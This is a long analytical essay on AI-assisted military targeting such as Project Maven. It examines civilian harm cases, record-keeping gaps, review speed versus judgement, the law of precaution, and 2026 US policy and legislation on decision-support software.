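The Civilian Protection Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Center also developed the AI assistant that reportedly cut the time for assessing civilian surroundings by 97 per cent. If that figure held in wartime, nine people could produce as many assessments as 300 did before. A manager could easily conclude that nine were enough, even though the software doesn't replace people who can argue with a commander about an assessment. Similarly, a planner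 who believes that 20 people with Maven matched 2,000 might staff the next targeting cell with 20. There is no evidence that the assistant caused the cuts, and Hegseth opposed the programme for other reasons.

The nine who remained had little chance to argue with anyone. Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon kept them from investigating major incidents such as the Minab strike. Wes Bryant, who had led the Center's harm assessments, thought the Pentagon kept it open mainly so it could say it was obeying the law. The Pentagon's policy chief did say the department complied with the law because the Center was still operating with full-time staff. DoD OIG disagreed, noting that the law also requires the Center to carry out specific tasks.

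In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in its 2025 air campaign in Yemen, most of them in two strikes, as the programme was collapsing. No published investigation shows whether the missing staff would have stopped those strikes. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and several defence officials told Defense One that the commanders supported him.

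### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three US troops in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, heard the noise and stepped out of his home. Seconds later a missile destroyed the parked car beside him and killed him.

Later that month, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. In July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that the strike had killed one civilian. By then an Air Force general had sent the family a two-line condolence letter. The family says it received no compensation.

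Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, describes how CENTCOM responded when the reporters asked whether AI was the source of the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

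Airwars took the second statement to mean that the military can't tell whether it used AI in any particular strike, but the spokesperson was addressing only one strike and one official's remark about it. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, concluded that the military was not recording its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a choice of target. The military may instead keep records that don't show which information came from software, or the spokesperson may not have had access to the records.

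Whichever explanation is right, the first statement is weak evidence that AI played no part. If a strike file has no place to record the use of AI, an investigator will find no sign of it, even if an algorithm marked the car first. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

The case doesn't show that AI made a mistake. The car may have been the target the military intended, and al-Rawi may have reached it too late for any reviewer to notice. A record of who or what nominated the car, and when someone last checked the street, could settle both questions.

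### What missing records do to learning

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, 500 on targets that software nominated and 500 on targets that people nominated. Thirty of the strikes in the first group hit the wrong target, compared with ten in the second. If the force records where each nomination came from, a commander can see that strikes on the software's targets are wrong three times as often and that those targets need more checking. Otherwise, the commander sees only 40 errors in 1,000 strikes and has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

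If the force also learns of only one error in ten, the apparent total falls to four. An analyst who approved 200 of those targets would have got about eight wrong but would probably hear about one at most. An analyst who seldom hears about errors will tend to trust the software more and check it less.

In 2021, the DoD OIG found that CENTCOM had generally followed the required procedures before strikes, but had documented civilian casualties so inconsistently that it could not develop and apply the appropriate lessons. The 2022 plan included a shared database to standardise these records. The database was due to start operating on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it.

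At the hearing in May 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper about press reports that strikes in Iran had hit 22 schools. He said there was "no indication" of that, then acknowledged that CENTCOM had not investigated the reports, according to the transcript in *Gillibrand Presses The Pentagon On Cost Of Iran War* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Some of the reports may be wrong or concern Israeli strikes. Cooper added that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. That figure counts only what CENTCOM chose to investigate, so it should not be read as an error rate.

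### The case that refusal is real

Defenders of the process say that many people can reject a target before an attack. Analysts, a validation board, lawyers and a commander may all examine the target, and anyone who knowingly approves an unlawful attack risks punishment. Hegseth told senators that there is "a human in the loop on decisions that are made", and Cooper invited them to CENTCOM's headquarters to watch the process. On this view, a commander may approve nearly every target because the staff has already removed the doubtful ones.

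The 2021 finding that CENTCOM followed its procedures before strikes gives this view some independent support. But it predates the staff cuts and Maven's spread through the whole military, and reviewers can follow a procedure while approving every strike. The layers of review may also rely on the same outdated record, as they did before the Belgrade embassy bombing. Punishment depends on someone reporting and investigating violations, and a second DoD OIG evaluation in 2021 found that CENTCOM's procedures for doing so were inconsistent with Pentagon policy.

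### How to tell good filtering from rubber-stamping

An approval rate can't settle the argument by itself, because it depends on what reaches the reviewer:

refusal rate = share wrong × catch rate + share right × rate of mistaken refusals

A low refusal rate can mean that few nominations were wrong or that the reviewer missed most of the wrong ones. The table shows two hypothetical targeting cells that never refuse a valid target.

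| | Good earlier filtering | Rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong nominations refused | 19 | 19 |
| Approval rate | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 19% |
| Wrong targets approved | 1 | 81 |

An inspector could tell the two cells apart by slipping 50 target folders with known mistakes into the normal flow. The inspector would withdraw any approved folders before they reached a firing unit. The first cell would refuse about 47 of the 50, and the second about ten. The folders would have to contain the kinds of mistake that occur in practice, including a few that reviewers can find only by looking outside the file. Reviewers who suspect a test may also take more care than usual, so the test would probably overstate how many errors they normally catch.

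Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a very short review time can rule out an examination. But a long one doesn't prove that the reviewer examined the evidence, because a person can look at a screen for ten minutes while thinking about something else. It would be more informative to check whether reviewers spend longer on ambiguous targets and refuse more nominations as the software's confidence falls. A reviewer who refuses 2 per cent of nominations at every level of confidence is probably not responding to the evidence.

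People can also appeal an insurer's denial. ProPublica reported that a congressional letter to Cigna noted that about 80 per cent of its denials were overturned on appeal in a different group of cases, where approval was sought before treatment. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so an overturn rate would have missed most of its mistakes.

Nobody can appeal a target nomination, but a force could have a separate team re-examine a random sample of approved targets, with fresh images and no time limit. In a sample of 200, the team would probably find no wrong targets from the first cell and about 16 from the second. Outsiders don't have such results for any AI-assisted targeting cell. The DoD OIG advisory *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting* also recommends better targeting practices, but its full text is classified.

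## Does faster processing leave more time for judgement or less?

Software that gathers data faster saves time for a targeting staff. The staff can spend that time examining each target for longer or working through more targets. Their superiors can also assign fewer people to the work.

### The case for speed

CSIS quotes Drew Cukor as recalling that collecting data took 97 per cent of the time and analysis only 3 per cent. In an eight-hour shift, 3 per cent is about 14 minutes. If software halved the collection time, an analyst could spend more than four hours of the shift on analysis, about 17 times as long as before. Cukor was giving an impression, but even if collection took only 60 per cent of the shift, halving it would give the analyst 75 per cent more time for analysis.

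Software can also find evidence that nobody would otherwise have read. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019 and favours using AI to help select targets, told Task & Purpose that because there were too few analysts, "we oftentimes were leaving a lot of information on the floor". The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Some of what goes unread could be evidence against a strike, such as a picture of children in a yard. A reviewer may therefore make a better decision in ten minutes with a complete file than in an hour with an incomplete one.

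Tired or overloaded people make mistakes too. Stanley testified that analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days searching drone video for tiny anomalies. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988, and that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Relieving people of routine work could improve their decisions even if they had no more time to make them.

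CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because users can check the AI's labels in the same program. In *Beyond Targeting*, CSET similarly expects decision-support software to make military processes faster and less labour-intensive "while maintaining quality and human judgement". It bases this on two case studies, of ammunition supply and air sortie planning, that project what such tools could do. Both make a good case that a force could work faster and keep its standards, but neither gives error rates from before and after adopting such tools to show that any force has done so.

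David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign, told Task & Purpose that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Fast data processing can meet that standard. He did not say how much time or evidence a person needs to exercise such judgement.

### When delay costs lives

A paper by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the military reasons for haste before criticising it. Commanders observe a situation, make sense of it, decide and act, then start again. A force that completes this cycle faster can act again before its opponent has adjusted to the last move. ARI adds that if an enemy jams communications, a weapon waiting for approval may never get it. That is a reason to want autonomous weapons, but it has little bearing on how fast a headquarters should approve targets. Ross Coffman,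 the retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace people with AI in their forces, which would make their decisions faster still.

Delay does the most harm when troops are under fire. Suppose a rocket launcher is shelling a base and killing one soldier every 20 minutes on average. If the staff have identified the launcher correctly, ten more minutes of checking will lead to an average of 0.5 more deaths. Suppose also that 10 per cent of such nominations are wrong, that a strike on a wrong one would kill six civilians, and that the extra ten minutes would raise the share of wrong nominations caught from 50 to 70 per cent. The extra check would then save an average of 0.12 civilian lives (0.1 × 0.2 × 6) and lose an average of 0.45 soldiers' lives (0.9 × 0.5). If every life counts equally, the officer does better to strike without the extra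 check.

If the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, the same check saves 0.12 lives and loses none. Even for the launcher, the check is worth making once about 30 per cent of nominations are wrong. Urgency therefore justifies quick reviews of some targets, but it is a weak reason for a quick review of the preplanned targets that American forces struck on the first day in Iran. Commanders may have wanted to hit them all at once for surprise, but staff could have finished the reviews beforehand.

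A short kill chain can also protect civilians by reducing the time between the last look at a target and the strike. In Gaza, the Israeli air force bombed a house seven hours after staff had located a man there, and he had already left.

### Where 55 saved minutes can go

Consider an analyst who needs an hour for each target, with 58 minutes to prepare the evidence and two to examine it. This is close to Cukor's ratio. Software then cuts the preparation to three minutes. The number of targets the analyst can handle is:

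targets per hour = 60 ÷ (minutes of preparation + minutes of examination)

The table assumes that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong. It also uses invented catch rates, with the analyst catching 30 per cent of the wrong nominations in two minutes, 60 per cent in 12 and 80 per cent in 57.

| Use of the saved time | Examination per target | Targets per hour | Share of time spent examining | Wrong approvals in 100 hours |
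|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 2 minutes | 1 | 3% | 7 |
| All on the same target | 57 minutes | 1 | 95% | 2 |
| Some on each | 12 minutes | 4 | 80% | 16 |
| All on more targets | 2 minutes | 12 | 40% | 84 |

If the analyst uses all the saved time for more targets, the share of the hour spent examining targets rises from 3 per cent to 40. Cukor could truthfully say that automation had given analysts far more time for analysis, even though they examined each target for no longer than before.

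Splitting the time lets the analyst examine each target for six times as long, and the analyst wrongly approves 4 per cent of nominations instead of 7. But the number of wrong approvals still more than doubles, because the analyst handles four times as many targets. A commander could reasonably accept this if the extra targets were important. For people living near those targets, the better review doesn't make up for the larger number of strikes.

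A force that doesn't want more targets can use the time saved to cut staff, but then it can't spend those hours on longer reviews. One analyst with the software can do the work of twelve without it, at two minutes of examination per target. CSET lists "less manpower" among the benefits of decision-support software.

### What armed forces did with the time

The officer who told Bloomberg he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30, had cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He used the saved time to sign off on more targets. He did not say how he divided his time between fetching data and examining the target, so he may still have examined each one for longer. For example, if fetching data had taken 100 of the original 120 seconds and now took ten, he would be examining each target for 35 seconds instead of 20.

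When Stanley described Maven's success in Iran to Congress, he mainly cited the number of targets struck and the time saved. He also reported four times as many users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. In Iraq and Afghanistan, he said, "scaling operations meant scaling people". The contrast suggests that the Pentagon values the software for letting the same staff handle more work. Stanley said that Maven's engineers built tools to "amplify human judgment", but in his written testimony he gave no count of the errors those tools helped people catch.

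Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, made a similar connection in early 2024. The Independent quotes her as saying that the command was using computer vision to find possible threats and had "certainly had more opportunities to target" in the previous two to three months. Armed groups were attacking American forces in the region around that time, so the fighting may explain the increase better than the software does.

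The public record suggests that much of the saved time has gone into handling more targets. The evidence is indirect, since no force has published how long its staff examined targets before and after it adopted AI. After the Minab strike, CENTCOM also put some of Maven's capacity into checking by adding functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

Incentives help explain why militaries tend to use faster processing to strike more targets rather than to spend longer on each decision. A commander can count the day's strikes that evening, but a mistake may take months to confirm, if anyone investigates it. Lee reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage. According to Common Dreams, he advocates "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of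 engagement". Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

Commanders can change these incentives. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of incidents, reports that when commanders in Afghanistan stressed sparing civilians as well as being effective, their forces looked for ways to carry out missions at less risk to civilians. Staff would probably spend the time saved on checking targets if their commanders asked them to and gave them credit for the targets they rejected.

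Congress has put little pressure on the military to allow either more or less time for judgement. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* describes how little senior legislators knew about the use of AI in the Iran war. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a person was in the loop during strikes, and described Maven as helping to gather information for the people who decide. He may well be right on both points, but neither establishes how long a person spends in the loop, which could be two minutes or 57.

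### Did AI reduce civilian harm in Somalia?

Supporters of military AI often say that better information will spare civilians. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The hope is reasonable, because *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* identifies failure to notice civilians as one cause of harm, and software might detect them.

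In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined this claim for the monitoring group Airwars, in partnership with The Intercept. Katrina Manson reports in her book that the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before its introduction with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that local or other sources attributed to American forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

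| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

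The number of strikes rose, as one would expect with a tool for finding more targets, but the rise in harm per strike is less certain. The proportions work out to about nine harmful strikes in the first period and just over 30 in the second. With numbers this small, a gap that wide between the proportions would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the danger of each strike had not changed.

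Policy changed at about the same time. At the end of March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which, according to The War Horse, left American commanders freer to order strikes. Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each.

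The looser rules took effect more than eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. It would be fairer to compare strikes from April to November 2017, under the looser rules but without Maven, with those that followed. If harm had already risen by that summer, the change in rules would be the more likely cause. There may have been too few strikes in those eight months for a firm answer.

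Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi could therefore compare only two periods, not strikes with and without AI. If Maven contributed to one in ten of the later strikes and doubled the harm to civilians in those, the average harm per strike would rise by only 10 per cent, which would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of so many other changes. Shabibi acknowledges that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

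American figures would be a poor substitute for Airwars' records. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that under the relaxed standards the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. The official count of civilian deaths could then fall even if the strikes became no safer.

The analysis therefore doesn't show that Maven caused more deaths. Shabibi's main conclusion is that there is no evidence it reduced harm, and the counts support that. But the counts don't rule out a benefit, because Maven might have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. The results also concern early technology. Manson reports that the first models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. The models may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on footage from there.

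Software can find something that people missed without making it easier to judge. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an example from October 2019, when American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack.

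Barakat, a farm labourer who survived the attack, told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends had been driving him home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and took off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. If the vehicle had carried fighters, the detection might have saved American soldiers, but if Barakat's account is right, it led to an attack on three civilians. The commander had a decision to make only because the software had detected the vehicle. He had to judge who was inside while a raid was under way, with little time to find out.

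### The critics' case and the replies

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The notice for what was probably the same hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list includes no serving officers or Pentagon officials, who could have testified about how long reviews take.

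Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official and one of the five, told O'Connor in November that operators will make mistakes because the time they have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". He also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the processing that turns intelligence into recommendations. Ten analysts assembling a thousand target files by hand will make different mistakes, but a fault in one program can put the same mistake in all thousand, and a reviewer who has seen it in every file may take it for normal.

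His second point is easier to support than his first, because the Pentagon has not published how long reviews took in Iran.

ARI argues that speed and volume both make automation valuable and weaken human oversight. This is true of an incoming missile, which leaves only seconds to decide. But when the target is a factory, a force can use software to collect the evidence in minutes and still give an analyst a day to study it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the kill chain but warns that analysts must know when to question its recommendations. That advice can't help with errors that the screen doesn't show, such as the old label on the Minab school.

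Defenders of speed can reply that civilians also die when targeting is slow. The wrong entry for the school went uncorrected through years of unhurried reviews, and the Vincennes crew had no modern AI. Lewis, though a critic of how militaries use AI, partly agrees. In his experience civilian harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and he thinks the risk depends less on whether a human or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the result afterwards. But he also told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up the same errors.

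### Does a high strike rate bring strategic success?

Feldstein argued more broadly that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said AI targeting systems serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible and don't address whether striking them will achieve the war's aims.

O'Connor has a strong example in the Iran war. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first 24 hours and struck thousands of other targets in the following weeks. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor writes, Khamenei's son led the country, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, likewise argues that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI.

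One war is not proof that speed was useless, because nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone. Iran might have fired more missiles in the first week if American forces had taken longer to destroy its launchers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and the software was never meant to choose the war's aims. O'Connor also counts the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces had overwhelming firepower, as a relatively swift success. He contrasts it with Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where similar superiority brought less decisive results.

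A high strike rate also tends to bring diminishing returns, because a force that ranks its targets sensibly hits the most valuable ones first. O'Connor writes that by July Admiral Cooper had reportedly warned his superiors in Washington that most of the target list for Iran was used up. Faster processing can refill such a list with less important targets, or the force can lower its standard for what counts as a target, as the Israeli army reportedly did in Gaza on days when it ran short. With few targets left, a force has much less reason to hurry. By the summer, CENTCOM could have studied each new fixed target for hours with little military disadvantage, and kept its fastest reviews for launchers that were about to move.

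## What do law and policy require, and what would keep review effective?

No rule of international law sets a minimum time for examining a target. Attackers must do what is "feasible" to check it, and the main legal dispute about fast targeting is over what that word means. American policy also requires human judgment, but the Pentagon wrote that requirement for autonomous weapons, and it mostly does not cover software such as Maven.

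### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

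In the example of the rocket launcher beside the farm, staff have to establish that the shape under the trees is a launcher, then weigh the value of destroying it against the danger to the family in the farmhouse. If children run into the yard after the officer has approved the strike, someone has to reconsider it. They can do that only if a person or sensor is still watching the farm between approval and impact.

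When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and presume that a school or house is not in military use (Article 52). The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol adds that planners with even slight doubt must seek more information. At Minab, these rules would not have helped an officer who saw only the target file, because the file gave no reason for doubt.

The law judges attackers on what they could reasonably have known at the time. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information would have expected. A commander can't rely on ignorance of facts that a reasonable effort would have revealed.

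In 2000, a committee set up by the tribunal's prosecutor reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It said commanders need an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, but it advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible because officials at another agency had given them the wrong information. When several offices share an error, a court may find that none of the people who approved the strike committed a crime.

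### Which states the rules bind

The treaty has 174 parties, including Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as obligatory, binds them instead. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that customary law includes the duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and cancel unlawful attacks.

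The US government disputed parts of that study, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires feasible precautions. Since July 2023 it has also required staff to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. Israel also accepts a customary duty of precaution. Both governments can therefore agree with their critics that the duty exists but disagree about how much checking it requires.

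### Can a force plead lack of time?

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Other states use similar wording. On a permissive reading, those circumstances include workload, so if an officer has forty targets waiting and aircraft already in the air, and can give each target only a minute, then a minute of review is all that is feasible.

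Critics reply that the force created the shortage itself. Shoker and Dorsey argue that if a force speeds up its attacks before it understands the civilian surroundings, it is doubtful whether it took precautions at all. In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, question whether armed forces have to work so fast and argue that the unregulated use of decision-support systems harms civilians. The ICRC's 2019 position paper on AI in armed conflict similarly calls for people to keep enough time to deliberate, and to decide at human rather than machine speed.

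Article 57 supports the critics on one point, because the duty falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The officer with forty targets may have done everything feasible in the minute available, but that doesn't excuse a commander who could have assigned four more officers or postponed thirty of the strikes until the next day. Article 57 also requires constant care for civilians in military operations, which arguably covers the choice of pace.

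But military considerations count too, so the reason for the hurry matters. Staff have a good reason for a short check when a launcher is shelling a base, but an hourly targeting goal is not enough by itself. The commander would have to show what advantage the faster rate brought in that attack, such as destroying launchers before their crews could disperse.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that when a new tool makes an additional precaution feasible, the law may require a force that has the tool to take that precaution. If software can compare a whole target list with public maps overnight, a force that has it would struggle to argue that it had no time for the comparison. On this view, the law could come to require American planners to use the checks that CENTCOM added to Maven after the Minab strike. A drawback of this reasoning is that a force that never buys such a tool might face a lower standard.

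Others think existing law is enough. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that it can govern even autonomous weapons without a ban. Their reasoning applies more easily to software that leaves the decision to a person. A flexible standard also has practical advantages over a fixed minimum review time. A ten-minute minimum would stop a crew from hitting a launcher in the middle of an attack, and might lead another crew to think ten minutes is enough for an apartment block.

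That is a convincing argument against a fixed minimum, but a weaker one for leaving everything as it is. A flexible standard restrains a force only if someone can later find out what its reviewers knew and checked. CENTCOM could not say whether the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq was among those in which its technology chief had credited AI with a role. Shoker and Dorsey would reverse the burden of proof by requiring states to show, before using such systems, that their staff and software could together comply with the law.

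Criminal law leaves a further gap. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, but an officer who trusted a wrong label did not intend to hit a school. Bo has written about the same difficulty with autonomous weapons. The state can still be responsible for the strike under international law.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

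Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defines a weapon as autonomous if no person has to intervene again after activating it. A January 2023 revision did not radically change the policy, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), writes that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A person could meet this requirement by assessing an area and releasing a weapon that then finds its own targets there.

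An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before its use in operations. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

These reviews do not cover a decision-support system such as Maven, because it isn't a weapon and a person orders the strike. If the same software selected the launcher as a target and fired at it without a further order, the software and the weapon together would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive. If an officer has to click before the weapon fires, the system is exempt from the strictest reviews, and the directive does not specify how long the officer must spend on the target before clicking. The law of war and the Pentagon's general rules on testing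 software still apply.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the directive's definitions without replacing them. The Pentagon's broader policy favours speed. In a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

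In its doctrine, the Pentagon also reportedly foresees AI systems that initiate actions while people monitor them. On Sayler's reading, "appropriate" human judgment could permit this if a commander had set the limits beforehand. If the actions include strikes, however, targets that reviewers have no time to examine would be struck instead of held. Suppose a staff can examine 60 of the 100 nominations that arrive in an hour. The other 40 targets wait if each strike needs approval, but if the system proceeds unless somebody objects, it strikes them without human examination.

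### The 2026 bills in Congress

Both chambers of Congress proposed rules for decision-support software in their drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The House proposal began as section 1513 of a subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, and later became section 1524. It would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The draft names operational planning, target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets).

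The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Much of the text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The table compares the main House and Senate provisions.

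| | House, section 1524 | Senate, section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered besides autonomous weapons | Software that supports or influences decisions about force | Military AI used in targeting |
| Method | The Pentagon rewrites its own policy within a year | Congress sets the standards in law |
| Human role | Name the commanders who authorise, supervise and end a use of force | Commanders and operators can supervise, intervene and terminate, and understand the context |
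| Records | The Pentagon sets requirements for audits and tracing | Systems keep the data and logic behind target selection |
| Minimum review time or limit on pace | None | None |

The Senate text would also require training in how to question or override AI outputs, and a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

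Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares these provisions with several Senate bills, finds that the proposals don't specify how much time and information an operator needs. They also don't address the consequences of a faster pace. A force could record every target, name a responsible commander and train its operators to disagree, and still give them only 20 seconds to review each target. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to helping a hurried reviewer because it would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. That would help with a blurred image, but not with an outdated record that the software treats as certain.

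Neither the House nor the Senate provision appears to have become law. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in mid-July to protest the Iran war. The House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put AI safeguards in the bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists House texts but no compromise text agreed with the Senate, which Congress usually passes in December or January.

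The act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, including operational systems with at least 500 users a year. Maven has more than 50,000 users. But the assessment method isn't due until June 2027, and the results aren't due until January 2028. Congress let the Pentagon set the performance thresholds, so the assessments may not measure how well reviewers catch the software's errors.

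### The Geneva talks and the call for a halt

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

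Decision-support systems probably fall outside the new rules. Drafts from the earlier talks described an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. With Maven or Lavender, a person intervenes, if only briefly. If the negotiators defined human intervention to require an informed examination, a one-second click would not qualify, and some systems labeled as decision support would count as autonomous weapons.

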